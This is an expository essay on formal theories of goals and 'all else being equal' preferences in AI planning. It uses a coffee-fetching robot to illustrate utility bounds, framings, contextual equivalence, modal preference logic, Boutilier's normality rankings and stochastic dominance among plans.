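Harriet's case shows how the rule fails when some successful outcomes are better than others. Suppose one plan is certain to produce coffee but spends the money and breaks the vase, for a score of 10. Another has a 99 per cent chance of producing coffee with the money and vase safe, which scores 17, and a 1 per cent chance of the worst outcome, which scores 0. The second plan has an expected utility of 16.83, but the rule selects the first because it is slightly more likely to produce coffee.

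Wellman and Doyle add that a utility function with two values handles only one goal and doesn't specify how to combine several goals or trade one off against another. Their definition still allows an agent to have such a function, since coffee would then be strictly better for every residual. They object to assuming that every statement of a goal implies one.

### Bounds on everything else

In 1990, Haddawy and Hanks proposed bounds on how much utility can vary within each part of the goal-state partition. Such bounds would let a planner reject a plan without working out everything it might cause.

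The first version of Harriet shows how this works. Outcomes with coffee score between 10 and 17, and outcomes without it score between 0 and 7. Suppose one plan produces coffee with probability p₁ and another with probability p₂. The first plan has an expected utility of at least 10p₁, and the second of at most 17p₂ + 7(1 − p₂), or 7 + 10p₂. The first plan is therefore certain to be better if

10p₁ > 7 + 10p₂, or p₁ − p₂ > 0.7.

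If one plan has a 90 per cent chance of coffee and a second has a 10 per cent chance, Robbie can reject the second without knowing what either does to the vase. Haddawy and Hanks derive a more elaborate test of this kind for goals with deadlines. It lets a planner discard some plans before finishing them.

The 0.7 is the 7 points by which everything else can vary, divided by the 10 points that coffee adds. The test can therefore succeed only when the goal is worth more than all the other variation together. If the vase is an heirloom worth 40 points, everything else can vary by 43 points, and the test could not settle even a choice between certain coffee and no chance of coffee.

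This is why the approach fails when objectives compete. The coffee bounds are useful only if coffee outweighs the vase and the money together, and similar bounds on the vase goal are useful only if the vase outweighs the coffee and the money together. Both cannot be true, so when the points add up in this way, the method works for at most one of an agent's goals. An attribute such as profit may have no upper limit, so there may be no finite bound to set.

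Wellman and Doyle's comparison avoids this difficulty because the residual is the same on both sides.

### A fixed bonus for each goal

Another approach is to give each goal a fixed bonus and add up the bonuses that an outcome earns. The scores for the first version of Harriet work this way. They rank all 28 pairs of outcomes, whereas the coffee goal alone ranks four. Robbie can work out that coffee is worth buying, because 10 is more than 3, and that it isn't worth breaking an heirloom for.

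The 1998 model of Haddawy and Hanks develops this idea. Each goal has its own utility function, which can give credit for partial success or for finishing slightly late. Another function covers resources such as fuel and money. In the simplest version, total utility is

U = k₁U₁ + … + kₙUₙ + k_R U_R,

where U₁ to Uₙ measure how well the outcome satisfies each goal, U_R measures the use of resources, and the k's are weights. The ratio of two weights gives the rate at which the agent would trade one thing for the other. *Utility-Directed Planning* uses a similar model for goals with soft deadlines, whose value depends on when the agent achieves them.

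Goals of this kind can still guide a search. Haddawy and Hanks describe a planner called PYRRHUS, which its developers tested on 13 cargo-delivery problems. Search rules written for reaching a goal also helped it find the best plan. They usually saved even more time when it was looking for the best plan, because finding one good plan early let the program reject many others. A second planner, DRIPS, found the best of 41 plans for delivering tomatoes after calculating the expected utility of 12. In a medical problem with more than 6,000 plans, it avoided evaluating 89 per cent of them. The results come from small sets of problems, but they are evidence against the worry that any richer notion of a goal would make planning impractical.

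Wellman and Doyle had already objected in 1991 that using fixed bonuses, although consistent with their definition, assumes much more than people ordinarily mean by a goal. A fixed bonus is the same whatever else is true. This fails for the walker's map and phone, because once he has one, the other adds nothing. It also fails for Haddawy and Hanks's own example of a truck that must be both fuelled and loaded by 7 a.m., because fuelling an empty truck achieves nothing, and neither does loading one without fuel. They therefore treat "fuelled and loaded" as a single goal with two interacting parts.

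Wellman and Doyle's definition doesn't require this regrouping. Loading is strictly better if the truck has fuel and makes no difference if it doesn't, so it is a strict goal, and so is fuelling. But the definition gives the planner much less information. The planner can't use it to determine whether an on-time delivery is worth an extra gallon of fuel, as it could with the weighted model if someone had supplied the weights. Haddawy and Hanks propose to obtain the weights by asking people to choose between gambles, but they concede that checking all the required independence conditions would be impossible for many problems. Doyle and Wellman call the two approaches complementary. Theirs doesn't commit to an exact form of utility and may provide weaker information as a result.

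### Desire without commitment

Each of these accounts covers only the desirability of a goal. A person can desire many things she doesn't intend to pursue. Harriet may want to spend the weekend in Paris and also want to spend it in Rome, and she may want to win the lottery even though she hasn't bought a ticket. All of these can be goals under the 1991 definition, and they remain goals after she decides to stay at home.

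An *intention* also involves a commitment to act. Wellman and Doyle refer readers to Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990) for an analysis of commitment, and say they ultimately want a theory that covers both preference and commitment. They think much of the practical value of goals comes from commitment, because it fixes some attributes of the outcome and leaves the planner with fewer to consider. Once Robbie is committed to fetching coffee, he has to compare only the four outcomes with coffee instead of all eight.

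The same simplification can lead to a bad decision, as in Robbie's trek through the desert. The desirability of coffee doesn't settle whether to commit to getting it. Wellman and Doyle point out that achieving a goal may not raise expected utility, because it can have bad effects on other attributes. Haddawy and Hanks describe a truck that should be clean and at the depot by noon, when the only road there is muddy. The value of a clean truck may not depend on where it is, but driving it to the depot still makes it dirty.

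### The logic of relative desire

The definitions of goal and strict goal compare a condition only with its own absence, but Harriet may also want to tell Robbie that an intact vase matters more to her than coffee. In a companion paper published later in 1991, Doyle and colleagues extended the definition to comparisons between any two propositions.

An outcome in their logic assigns "true" or "false" to each of a set of elementary statements, which they call atoms. The *support* of a sentence is the smallest set of atoms that determines whether it is true. They write p ≥ q, or "p over q", if, whenever two outcomes agree on all the atoms outside the supports of p and q, an outcome with p and without q is at least as good as one with q and without p. The comparison is strict, p > q, if p ≥ q is true and q ≥ p is false. A proposition p is a *desire* if p ≥ ¬p. This matches the definition of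 a goal when the attributes are yes-or-no and the framing is exact.

Suppose Harriet says "vase intact over coffee". This adds two comparisons to those that follow from her separate goals. An intact vase without coffee is at least as good as coffee with a broken vase, whether she has kept her money in both cases or spent it in both. Robbie now knows not to break the vase to get coffee if her money is the same either way.

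Much of von Wright's system reappears in this logic. The comparison between "p without q" and "q without p" is his expansion principle, and contraposition is a theorem. Amplification becomes two theorems, one for adding a circumstance to both sides and one for removing it, with restrictions on which atoms the sentences can share.

Using support also removes the problem von Wright's system had with a longer, equivalent version of the coffee goal that mentioned the vase. Both versions have the same support in this logic, because the presence of coffee alone determines whether they are true. Doyle and colleagues show that replacing a sentence with an equivalent one never changes a relative desire.

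In general, p ≥ q and q ≥ r do not imply p ≥ r. Suppose q is a statement that is always true, such as "there is coffee or there isn't". No outcome makes q false, so there is nothing to compare, and both "no coffee" ≥ q and q ≥ "coffee" hold automatically. If transitivity always held, "no coffee" ≥ "coffee" would follow, whatever Harriet wanted. The inference is valid when p and r are single atoms or their negations and the three sentences have no atoms in common.

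Two desires with no atoms in common combine into a desire for both if each is an atom, a negated atom, or several of these joined by "and". But a desire for both doesn't imply a desire for either one. Harriet would most like the oven to be on with a cake in it. Her second choice is a cold, empty oven, her third is a hot, empty one, and her last is a cold oven with the cake in it. Turning on the oven and putting in the cake are each good steps only if she does both. Planners routinely split a goal into subgoals like these. Doyle and colleagues warn that a planner that treats each subgoal as desirable may make choices that conflict with the preferences behind the original goal.

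Their logic also allows comparisons limited to certain outcomes. They write p ≥ᵣ q if p is over q among the outcomes in which r is true. The third version of Harriet doesn't desire coffee in general, but she desires it if the vase is intact and strictly desires the absence of coffee if the vase is broken. More generally, if an agent ranks every pair of outcomes and p is not over q, then q is strictly over p under some restriction.

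Three years later, Doyle and Wellman concluded that such a logic supports only the simplest inferences, essentially those von Wright had already found, unless it has a better account of what "all else being equal" means.

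## What it means for everything else to be equal

In Wellman and Doyle's definition, "everything else" means the other attributes on a chosen list. Different lists can describe the same outcomes, and a proposition that is a goal under one list may not be a goal under another.

### One raincoat, two descriptions

Wellman and Doyle show this with three propositions, which we can apply to Harriet: p says that she has a raincoat on, q that she is outside in the rain, and r that her dog is free of fleas. All else being equal, she prefers a dog without fleas to one with them, and being out of the rain to being in it. She prefers wearing the raincoat when she is in the rain and not wearing it when she isn't. These scores fit that description, with 2 points to add whenever the dog has no fleas:

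| | In the rain | Out of the rain |
|---|---|---|
| Raincoat | 4 | 7 |
| No raincoat | 0 | 10 |

The obvious framing has the attributes p, q and r, and it is exact because all eight combinations are possible. Being out of the rain gains Harriet 3 points if she has the raincoat on and 10 if she doesn't, so ¬q is a goal, and so is r. Wearing the raincoat gains her 4 points in the rain but loses her 3 out of it, so neither p nor ¬p is a goal.

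I now describe the same outcomes with four attributes: p, r, p ∧ ¬q ("raincoat and no rain") and ¬p ∧ ¬q ("no raincoat and no rain"). I leave the dog out of the table because it is the same on both sides of every comparison that matters here.

| Outcome | p | p ∧ ¬q | ¬p ∧ ¬q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raincoat, in the rain | true | false | false |
| No raincoat, in the rain | false | false | false |
| Raincoat, out of the rain | true | true | false |
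| No raincoat, out of the rain | false | false | true |

To test p, we need two rows that differ only in the p column. The two rain rows do, but the two dry rows differ in all three columns. If Harriet takes her raincoat off in dry weather, "raincoat and no rain" stops being true, so all else is no longer equal. That leaves only the comparison in the rain, where the raincoat is better, so p is a strict goal in this split framing.

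Harriet's preferences are the same in both cases. The split framing also satisfies the rules, because different outcomes get different lists and none of its attributes is completely determined by the others.

### When framings agree

Wellman and Doyle's Proposition 1 gives a condition under which goals carry over from one framing to another. A framing φ *subsumes* a framing φ′ if any two outcomes with the same residual in φ′ also have the same residual in φ. Every comparison made in φ′ is then also made in φ, which may include others. It follows that:

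- if γ is a goal in φ, it is a goal in φ′;
- if γ is a strict goal in φ′, then ¬γ is not a goal in φ.

A proposition that passes every test in φ must pass the smaller set of tests in φ′. If γ is strictly better in some comparison in φ′, the same comparison counts against ¬γ in φ. The obvious raincoat framing subsumes the split one, so the flea-free dog is a goal in both. But we can't use this result to infer that p is a goal in the obvious framing because it is one in the split framing.

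Wellman and Doyle add that an exact framing subsumes all others, so that a goal in an exact framing is a goal in every framing. Their definitions don't support this. Suppose coffee is worth 10 points to Harriet and her heirloom vase 40, and nothing else matters. Coffee is a goal in the exact framing with the attributes "coffee" and "vase intact". A second framing replaces "vase intact" with "match", which is true if there is both coffee and an intact vase, or neither. All four combinations are still possible, so this framing is exact too. But when "match" is false, the comparison is between coffee with a broken vase (10 points) and no coffee with an intact vase (40 points), so coffee isn't a goal in this framing. The two framings pair the outcomes differently, so neither subsumes the other.

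Proposition 2 concerns ambiguous cases like the raincoat. If neither γ nor ¬γ is a strict goal in some framing, then either γ is neutral in every framing, or γ is a strict goal in one nonredundant framing and ¬γ is a strict goal in another. The split framing made the raincoat a goal by separating the two dry outcomes. If we instead separate the two rain outcomes, with the attributes "raincoat and rain" and "no raincoat and rain", we compare only the dry outcomes. Harriet is 3 points better off without the raincoat in dry weather, so ¬p becomes a strict goal.

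The individual comparisons behind these opposite results are all correct, but errors arise when someone passes on a goal without its framing. A planner given only the information that the raincoat is a goal, and using the obvious attributes, will conclude that Harriet should wear it in the sun.

### Three repairs

Wellman and Doyle suggest three ways to deal with a proposition like p, though they leave a full treatment for elsewhere.

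One solution is to build the condition into the goal. The proposition ¬q ∨ p, "I am out of the rain or I am wearing a raincoat", is a goal in a framing with the attributes ¬q ∨ p, ¬p ∨ q, q and r. It is false only when Harriet is in the rain without a raincoat, and she prefers the outcome where she is in the rain with a raincoat and the other attributes are the same. The attribute ¬p ∨ q, "I am not wearing a raincoat or I am in the rain", is also a goal, because it is false only when she wears the raincoat in dry weather. Together, the two goals express her preference for wearing the raincoat in the rain and not wearing it in dry weather.

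This repair still depends on which other attributes are on the list. If they include both p and q, they determine whether ¬q ∨ p is true, so it can't change while they stay the same. There are then no outcomes to compare, so ¬q ∨ p and its negation both count as goals and neither is strict. The formula also grows with every exception, such as Harriet not wanting the raincoat in the rain when she is on her way to swim.

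Another repair is to name a more fundamental goal, such as "I am dry". If raincoats always work and rain is the only way to get wet, this is true in exactly the same outcomes as ¬q ∨ p. It is more useful when outcomes include more detail, because a robot that knows Harriet wants to be dry can offer her an umbrella or reject a raincoat that leaks, provided it knows what keeps people dry. But Harriet is dry in good weather with or without the raincoat, so explaining why she takes it off requires another goal, such as comfort. A more fundamental goal may also still have exceptions, since a swimmer doesn't want to stay dry.

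The remaining option is to state the goal conditionally. If we consider only outcomes in which Harriet is out in the rain, p is a goal in an exact framing of those outcomes. We have to state her wish to be out of the rain separately, over the full set of outcomes, because she is in the rain in every outcome of the restricted set.

Conditions allow as much freedom as framings do, since p is a strict goal in the rain and ¬p is a strict goal out of it. In Doyle and Wellman's later theory, narrowing a restriction never reverses a goal, but a strict goal can stop being strict if the narrower restriction leaves out every outcome in which the goal made a difference. The conditional form still seems the safest repair for giving instructions, because the statement includes the condition "when I'm out in the rain", although the robot has to know whether it is raining.

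### Contextual equivalence

In 1994, Doyle and Wellman replaced the fixed list of attributes with a direct account of which outcomes count as otherwise the same. The account uses *equivalence relations*, which sort outcomes into groups so that each outcome belongs to exactly one group. Let P(Ω) be the set of all propositions and E(Ω) the set of all equivalence relations on Ω. A *contextual equivalence* is a function

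η : P(P(Ω)) → E(Ω).

The function η assigns an equivalence relation to each set of propositions, and that set serves as the context. If η puts ω and ω′ in the same group in the context of p and q, we write ω ≡ ω′ mod p, q.

Doyle and Wellman then define p ≥ q, or "p over q", to mean that ω ≿ ω′ whenever:

1. p is true and q is false in ω;
2. q is true and p is false in ω′;
3. ω ≡ ω′ mod p ∧ ¬q, ¬p ∧ q.

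As before, p is a goal if p ≥ ¬p. The two raincoat framings group the outcomes differently. For each state of the dog, the obvious framing puts the two rain outcomes in one group and the two dry outcomes in another. The split framing keeps the rain group but puts each dry outcome in its own group.

The grouping can also change with the question. Suppose a friend asks Harriet how much she minds being out in the rain. If "raincoat" and "rain" are both on a fixed list, whether she wears the raincoat has to stay the same when the weather changes, so one comparison has her standing in the rain without it. She would probably imagine dressing for the weather instead, and compare wearing the raincoat in the rain (4 points) with not wearing it in the dry (10). A contextual equivalence can group these two outcomes when the question is about rain, and still group outcomes by weather when the question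 is about the raincoat.

The definition of η leaves open how to group outcomes. If every outcome is alone in its group, there is nothing to compare, so every proposition is a goal but none is a strict goal. Putting all outcomes in one group gives the sweeping reading of "fetch me a coffee", where p is a goal only if every outcome with p is at least as good as every outcome without it.

Some outcomes can still go unranked when others are missing. Doyle and Wellman imagine five people: tall and thin, tall and trim, medium and thin, medium and trim, and short and fat. Someone prefers taller people to shorter ones and thinner people to fatter ones, all else being equal. These preferences don't rank the short, fat person against anyone, because nobody else is short or fat, though we might expect that person to come last. If we add a short, trim person, even a fictitious one, then the tall, trim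 person ranks above the short, trim one, who ranks above the short, fat one.

With no conditions on η, few inferences are valid. More are valid for a special class that Doyle and Wellman call *cartesian* contextual equivalences. If p is preferred to q both when r is true and when r is false, and r is suitably unrelated to both p and q, then p is preferred to q overall. Two goals that are independent in the right way also combine into a goal. Doyle and Wellman state these results without proofs. However, cartesian equivalences must behave much like a list of separate attributes, so the new theory recovers useful inferences partly by restoring the structure it had made optional.

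### How much of the world to compare

Taken literally, "everything else" includes too much. A cup of coffee uses up beans, leaves a dirty cup and raises Harriet's pulse, so no two possible worlds differ only in whether she has coffee. In *What is ceteris paribus preference?* (1996), Hansson proposed comparing contextually complete alternatives instead of whole worlds. These settle every matter relevant in the situation and leave out the rest. At the filling station, an alternative might specify Harriet's drink, its price and how long she waits, but not how many beans are left in the town.

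This is a more realistic account of what people compare when they choose, but somebody still has to decide what is relevant. If the alternatives don't specify the length of the wait, coffee in ten minutes and coffee in ten days are the same alternative, and Robbie has no reason to avoid the trek.

Even a short list may not allow an exact match. If coffee always costs money, no outcome includes both the coffee and the unspent money. Wellman and Doyle mention a version of their theory that replaces attributes with a measure of distance between outcomes, closely related to standard theories of counterfactuals. In those theories, what would have happened without the coffee depends on the situations without it that differ as little as possible from the actual one. A comparison based on distance could use the nearest outcome without coffee, even if Harriet has more money in it. This would require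 a standard for which differences are small.

### Writing the condition into the formula

Van Benthem and colleagues put the things to be held equal into the preference statement itself. They use modal logic, in which the truth of a formula at one possible world can depend on what is true at others. The worlds play the part of outcomes here. Let Γ be a set of formulas, and write w ≡Γ v if worlds w and v agree on the truth of every formula in Γ. The basic operator has this truth condition:

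⟨Γ⟩≤φ is true at w if and only if there is a world v such that v is at least as good as w, w ≡Γ v, and φ is true at v.

A strict version, ⟨Γ⟩<φ, requires v to be better than w. If Γ is empty, all worlds agree on it, so the non-strict version only requires φ to be true in some world at least as good as w.

We can then define a preference for p over q, with Γ held equal, to mean that ⟨Γ⟩≤q is false wherever p is true. In a complete ranking, every p-world is then strictly better than any q-world that agrees with it on Γ. To reproduce von Wright's idea, we let Γ contain every letter that does not occur in p or q.

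In the raincoat example without the dog, Harriet prefers p to ¬p, with Γ held equal, if ⟨Γ⟩≤¬p is false at both worlds where she wears the raincoat. In the first case, Γ = {q}, so only the rain has to stay the same.

- In the rain with the raincoat, she has 4 points. The only world without the raincoat that agrees on q gives her 0, so ⟨{q}⟩≤¬p is false.
- Out of the rain with the raincoat, she has 7 points. The world without the raincoat that agrees on q gives her 10, so ⟨{q}⟩≤¬p is true.

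The preference is therefore false. Now let Γ = {p ∧ ¬q, ¬p ∧ ¬q}, the two extra attributes of the split framing. The result in the rain is the same. Out of the rain, no world without the raincoat agrees with the raincoat world on both formulas, so ⟨Γ⟩≤¬p is false there as well, and the preference is true. The choice of Γ matters as much as the choice of framing, but it is explicit in the formula. Adding formulas to Γ can only remove comparisons, so it never makes a true preference of this kind false.

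The same device can express the game-theoretic idea of a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. A combination is an equilibrium if ⟨Γ⟩<⊤ is false for each player, where Γ lists the other players' strategies, ⊤ is a formula that is always true, and "better" means better for that player.

Most of von Wright's principles still hold in some form. Van Benthem and colleagues prove his amplification principle as a theorem, but his expansion principle holds only from left to right. Transitivity can fail when a preference is true only because there is nothing to compare, as it does in the logic of relative desire.

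### Finite and infinite sets

When Γ is finite, we can translate the operator into a simpler logic that doesn't mention Γ. For example, ⟨{q}⟩≤φ is true in either of two cases:

- q is true, and some world at least as good makes both q and φ true;
- q is false, and some world at least as good makes q false and φ true.

A set Γ of n formulas gives 2ⁿ cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, van Benthem and colleagues' axioms are complete when Γ is finite, meaning they suffice to prove every formula that is true at all worlds in all models of the logic.

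Γ would have to be infinite if "everything else" covered infinitely many matters. The translation would then be infinitely long, and the logic can express conditions that only infinite models satisfy. For example, let Γ contain, for each number n, the formula "there is a chain of n steps from here, each to a better world". Suppose ⟨Γ⟩<⊤ is true at w, so that some better world v agrees with w on all these formulas. If a chain of n steps starts at v, then a chain of n + 1 steps starts at w, by way of v, and one must also start at v because v agrees with w. Repeating the argument gives chains of every finite length from v, which requires infinitely many worlds.

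A 2007 draft by van Benthem and colleagues includes an argument meant to prove completeness for infinite sets as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits them only with the finite result and, in 2025, still lists an axiomatisation for arbitrary infinite sets as an open problem. It reports that in 2011 Seligman and Girard axiomatised part of the full logic, and all of it under an alternative semantics that they gave.

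### All else equal or all else normal

All these accounts require a preference to hold in every circumstance they consider, however unusual. If those circumstances include poisoned wine, a man who prefers red wine to white except when only the red is poisoned has a preference that fails this requirement. Most listeners would still accept that he prefers red, because they would take him to mean under normal conditions, which exclude poisoned wine.

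Van Benthem and colleagues call these the equality and normality readings of *ceteris paribus*. Suppose the normal conditions form a finite list, such as "the red is not poisoned" and "the meal is not fish". The equality reading requires the preference to hold for every combination of their truth values. The normality reading requires it only when all the conditions are true, which is one case out of 2ⁿ for n independent conditions. A preference that holds on the equality reading therefore also holds on the normality reading, but the wine drinker's preference shows that the reverse isn't true.

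The normality reading is closer to ordinary speech, but the logic doesn't supply the list of normal conditions. Whoever builds the model has to choose it, and often nobody can make it complete. For example, the wine might be corked or stolen, or the drinker might be about to drive. One way to avoid needing a complete list is to rank worlds by how normal they are as well as how good.

### Boutilier's two rankings

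The computer scientist Craig Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*, developed this approach in a logic called QDT, a step towards a qualitative decision theory. It has one ranking of worlds by preference and another by normality, and neither requires numbers. Two kinds of statement describe them:

- I(B | A), "ideally B, given A", means that B is true in all the most preferred worlds where A is true.
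- A ⇒ B, "normally B, given A", means that B is true in all the most normal worlds where A is true.

Boutilier proves that his axioms for this logic are complete. Both kinds of statement allow exceptions. In one of his examples, a person prefers coffee in general, tea if the coffee urn is empty and coffee will be delayed, and coffee again if it is also late at night. These statements are consistent because each is only about the best worlds that meet its condition. On von Wright's account, the general preference for coffee would rule out the exception for tea. The wine drinker can also prefer red in general and white when the red is poisoned, while the normality ranking represents the fact that red wine is not usually poisoned.

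To find a goal, an agent starts with the facts it knows and adds whatever is normally true given those facts. It then looks for the most preferred worlds in which all of this holds. Suppose an agent most wants a dry day without an umbrella and least wants to be in the rain without one. It knows that the sky is cloudy and that cloudy days are usually rainy. If it considered only the clouds, the best possible world would be a dry one without an umbrella, so it would leave the umbrella at home. Once it adds the expected rain, its goal is to take the umbrella. If it then learns that the day will stay dry, it drops both the expectation and the goal.

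Boutilier's office robot shows why some known facts should not be held fixed. Its user prefers tea and a high thermostat setting when it rains, and coffee and a low setting otherwise. The robot knows that the sky is overcast, which normally means rain, and that the thermostat is set low. If it looked only at worlds that fit all these facts, it would leave the thermostat low, because a low setting is one of them. Boutilier therefore has the robot hold fixed only the expected facts it can't influence, here the overcast sky and the rain. It then brings tea and turns the thermostat up. Wellman and Doyle held everything outside the goal equal, including things the agent could change.

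### What the normality reading costs

Allowing exceptions makes it harder to apply a preference when new information arrives. Suppose a robot knows that blemished parts should ideally be painted and that a certain part is blemished. It can conclude that it should paint the part. If it then learns which warehouse the part is going to, the conclusion no longer follows by logic alone, because that warehouse might be an exception. An equality preference avoids this problem because it holds for every destination.

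Boutilier fills the gap with System Z, an assumption from research on default reasoning that each world is as preferred as the stated preferences allow. Nothing in those preferences makes the warehouse matter, so the robot can paint the part. But, as Boutilier acknowledges, System Z can stop applying one of two independent preferences after the other has failed. If Robbie knows that Harriet wants coffee and an intact vase, and the vase breaks, System Z treats coffee and no coffee as equally acceptable. On Wellman and Doyle's definition, coffee is still at least as good as no coffee, and on von Wright's it is still better. Boutilier cites modified systems that address this problem.

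A more serious difficulty comes from treating what is normal as certain. In Boutilier's example, a person who runs across a freeway normally reaches the other side safely, five minutes sooner than by using the crosswalk. An agent that adds the safe arrival to its beliefs will decide to run, because it cannot account for the small chance of being hit.

Boutilier calculates how much expected utility an agent can lose by such a decision. Let ε be an upper limit on the probability that the agent's default beliefs are false, and Δ the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. If the agent knows, or can assume by default, every relevant fact it can't control, the expected utility of its choice is at most εΔ below the best available. In the umbrella choice, if the forecast has at most a 0.1 probability of being wrong and the utilities of the outcomes span 10 points, the agent loses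 at most 1 point.

Suppose running across the freeway carries a one in a thousand chance of being hit, saving five minutes is worth 10 points, and being hit loses a million points. Running then has an expected utility about 990 points lower than using the crosswalk. We can't work this out from the two rankings, because they contain no common scale for weighing how unlikely an accident is against how bad it would be.

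## From a set of goals to a choice of plan

Harriet usually has several goals at once, and Robbie has to choose between whole plans. Wellman and Doyle therefore also use their definition in reverse, starting from a set of goals and working out which outcomes, and then which plans, the agent must rank above others.

### The order that goals induce

Let Γ be a set of goals. The residual is now everything that none of them mentions. Wellman and Doyle write ω ≿Γ ω′ if two conditions hold:

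1. ω and ω′ have the same residual;
2. ω satisfies every goal in Γ that ω′ satisfies.

Suppose Harriet wants coffee and an intact vase. If her money is gone either way, having both ranks at least as high as having neither. As with von Wright's procedure for the same two goals, this follows from changing one goal at a time and linking the steps by transitivity.

Each further goal ranks more of the 28 pairs in Harriet's example:

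| Goals | Residual | Pairs ranked | Pairs unranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | money, vase | 4 | 24 |
| coffee, vase intact | money | 10 | 18 |
| coffee, vase intact, money kept | nothing | 19 | 9 |

With two goals, the four outcomes in which the money is kept form six pairs, and the goals rank five of them. They don't rank coffee with a broken vase against no coffee with an intact one. The same is true when the money is spent, so the goals rank ten pairs in total. With three goals there is no residual, so all nine unranked pairs are conflicts between goals, in which each outcome satisfies a goal that the other fails.

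For n yes-or-no goals and no residual, the number of ranked pairs is 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ. For each goal, either both outcomes satisfy it, neither does, or only the higher-ranked one does. That gives 3ⁿ combinations, minus the 2ⁿ in which the two outcomes are the same. Ten goals rank 58,025 of 523,776 pairs, or about 11 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for three goals. Adding goals increases the number of ranked pairs, but also the share of all pairs left unranked because the goals conflict.

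### Nothing more follows from the goals

Wellman and Doyle's Proposition 3 implies that no other argument from the same goals can rank any of the remaining pairs in an exact framing, where every combination of attribute values is possible. In such a framing, ω ≿Γ ω′ holds if and only if ω ranks at least as high as ω′ in every preference order that makes all the members of Γ goals.

The argument by steps proves one half of this. The other half requires showing that, for any pair that fails at least one of the two conditions, some preference order respects all the goals and still puts ω′ above ω. If the residuals differ, Harriet might care more about having the residual of ω′ than about all her goals together. If the residuals are the same, ω′ must satisfy some goal that ω fails, and she might care more about that goal than about all the others. Robbie can't rule out either possibility using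 only the list of goals. Doyle and colleagues prove a similar theorem in their logic of relative desire, for goals that share no atoms.

The framing has to be exact because the argument by steps passes through intermediate outcomes. Suppose Harriet keeps her coffee in the vase, so no outcome gives her one without the other. Then there are no outcomes to compare for either goal, and both goals hold trivially, even if she would rather have neither the coffee nor the vase. The two conditions still rank having both above having neither. Wellman and Doyle handle such cases by adding the missing combinations to the set of outcomes and considering preferences over the enlarged set.

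### Four plans for one errand

In a predictable world, the ranking carries over directly to plans: one plan ranks at least as high as another if its outcome does. Suppose coffee, the money and the vase are all goals, and Robbie has four plans:

| Plan | Coffee | Money kept | Vase intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: buy a coffee at the café | yes | no | yes |
| B: do nothing | no | yes | yes |
| C: take the free coffee from behind the vase, knocking the vase over | yes | yes | no |
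| D: buy a coffee and knock the vase over on the way back | yes | no | no |

Plans A and C both satisfy every goal that D satisfies. A also saves the vase, and C also saves the money, so D is dominated. A, B and C each satisfy two goals and fail a different one, so they are unranked against one another.

Proposition 3 implies that each of the three could be the best. Here are three sets of preferences that fit the goals, with points that add up:

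| Plan | Coffee 10, money 3, vase 4 | Coffee 1, money 3, vase 4 | Coffee 10, money 5, vase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **14** | 5 | 14 |
| B | 7 | **7** | 9 |
| C | 13 | 4 | **15** |
| D | 10 | 1 | 10 |

If the only goal is coffee and Robbie reads it as a goal-state partition, A, C and D pass and B fails. He may then settle on D because he found it first, and he will never choose B, which is best in the middle column. If he puts all three goals into one test, all four plans fail and he has no basis for choosing. The first problem, choosing among plans that pass, also arises for plans that branch on what the agent observes along the way. Planners typically accept any such plan that reaches the goal on every branch. Shmaryahu, Hoffmann and Shani propose criteria, including dominance, for comparing the plans that qualify.

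Robbie can safely drop D while A or C is available, because whatever Harriet's preferences are, one of the remaining plans is at least as good. But D is better than B in the first and third columns, so Robbie has to reconsider D if the café runs out of lids and the free coffee turns out to be stale, which rules out both A and C.

The goals don't determine which of A, B and C he should choose. He can pick any of them without contradicting what he knows, though he may pick the wrong one. He can ask Harriet, or use numerical weights if someone has supplied them. He can also gather information about the world. If he looks behind the vase and finds room to reach round it, he has a fifth plan, which gets the coffee, keeps the money and leaves the vase intact. That plan dominates the other four, so he no longer needs to know how Harriet would trade one goal for another.

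### Why plans rarely share a residual

A dominates D only because the three goals cover everything in the example. Real plans also differ in how long they take, how much of Robbie's battery they use and whether they leave mud on the carpet. If A takes twelve minutes and D takes eleven, their residuals differ, and the goals no longer rank A above D because they leave open whether the extra minute matters more to Harriet than the vase.

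Each yes-or-no attribute that the goals don't mention reduces the share of pairs they rank. One such attribute reduces it from 68 to 32 per cent, and five reduce it to less than 2 per cent. A graded attribute such as time reduces it more, because two plans seldom take exactly the same time. Wellman and Doyle call the order extremely incomplete and conclude that goals alone usually can't justify what a planner does.

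Adding goals sometimes helps Robbie choose. If Harriet also prefers a shorter wait, Robbie can compare plans that take different times and reject any plan that is both slower and worse for the vase than another. But A is slower than D and better for the vase, so adding a goal of speed only lets Robbie recognise that the two goals conflict, not choose between the plans.

Indifference is more useful. Wellman and Doyle call an attribute neutral if changing it alone never makes an outcome better or worse. If a one-minute difference is neutral for Harriet, then A in twelve minutes is exactly as good as A in eleven, which is at least as good as D in eleven, so A dominates D after all. Goals never include information about neutrality, so someone has to add it.

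### Plans with uncertain results

For plans with uncertain results, Wellman and Doyle refer to *stochastic dominance*, a way to compare lotteries over outcomes using only a ranking of the outcomes.

A set of outcomes is an *upper set* if, whenever it contains an outcome, it also contains every outcome ranked at least as high. Under Harriet's goals, "coffee and an intact vase" is an upper set, and so is "coffee or an intact vase, or both". One lottery stochastically dominates another if it makes every upper set at least as probable as the other does.

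Suppose Robbie pays for the coffee whichever way he walks home. On either route he may spill the coffee or hit the vase:

| Outcome, with the money spent | Careful route | Quick route |
|---|---|---|
| coffee, vase intact | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| coffee, vase broken | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| no coffee, vase intact | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| no coffee, vase broken | 0 | 0.1 |

There are four upper sets to check:

| Upper set | Careful route | Quick route |
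|---|---|---|
| both goals | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| coffee | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| vase intact | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| at least one goal | 1 | 0.9 |

The careful route is at least as probable to reach each of them, so it dominates.

*A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) proves that this test is equivalent to one about utility. A lottery dominates another exactly when it has at least as high an expected value for every *increasing* function, one that never gives a higher-ranked outcome a lower number. When the set of outcomes is finite, expected utility equals the lowest possible value plus, for each step up to the next value, the size of the step times the probability of getting at least that far. The outcomes that get at least that far always form an upper set, so a lottery that makes every upper set at least as probable can't have a lower expected utility. In an exact framing, the increasing functions are the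 utility functions that fit the goals, so Robbie can reject the quick route without knowing how much Harriet values the vase or how she feels about risk.

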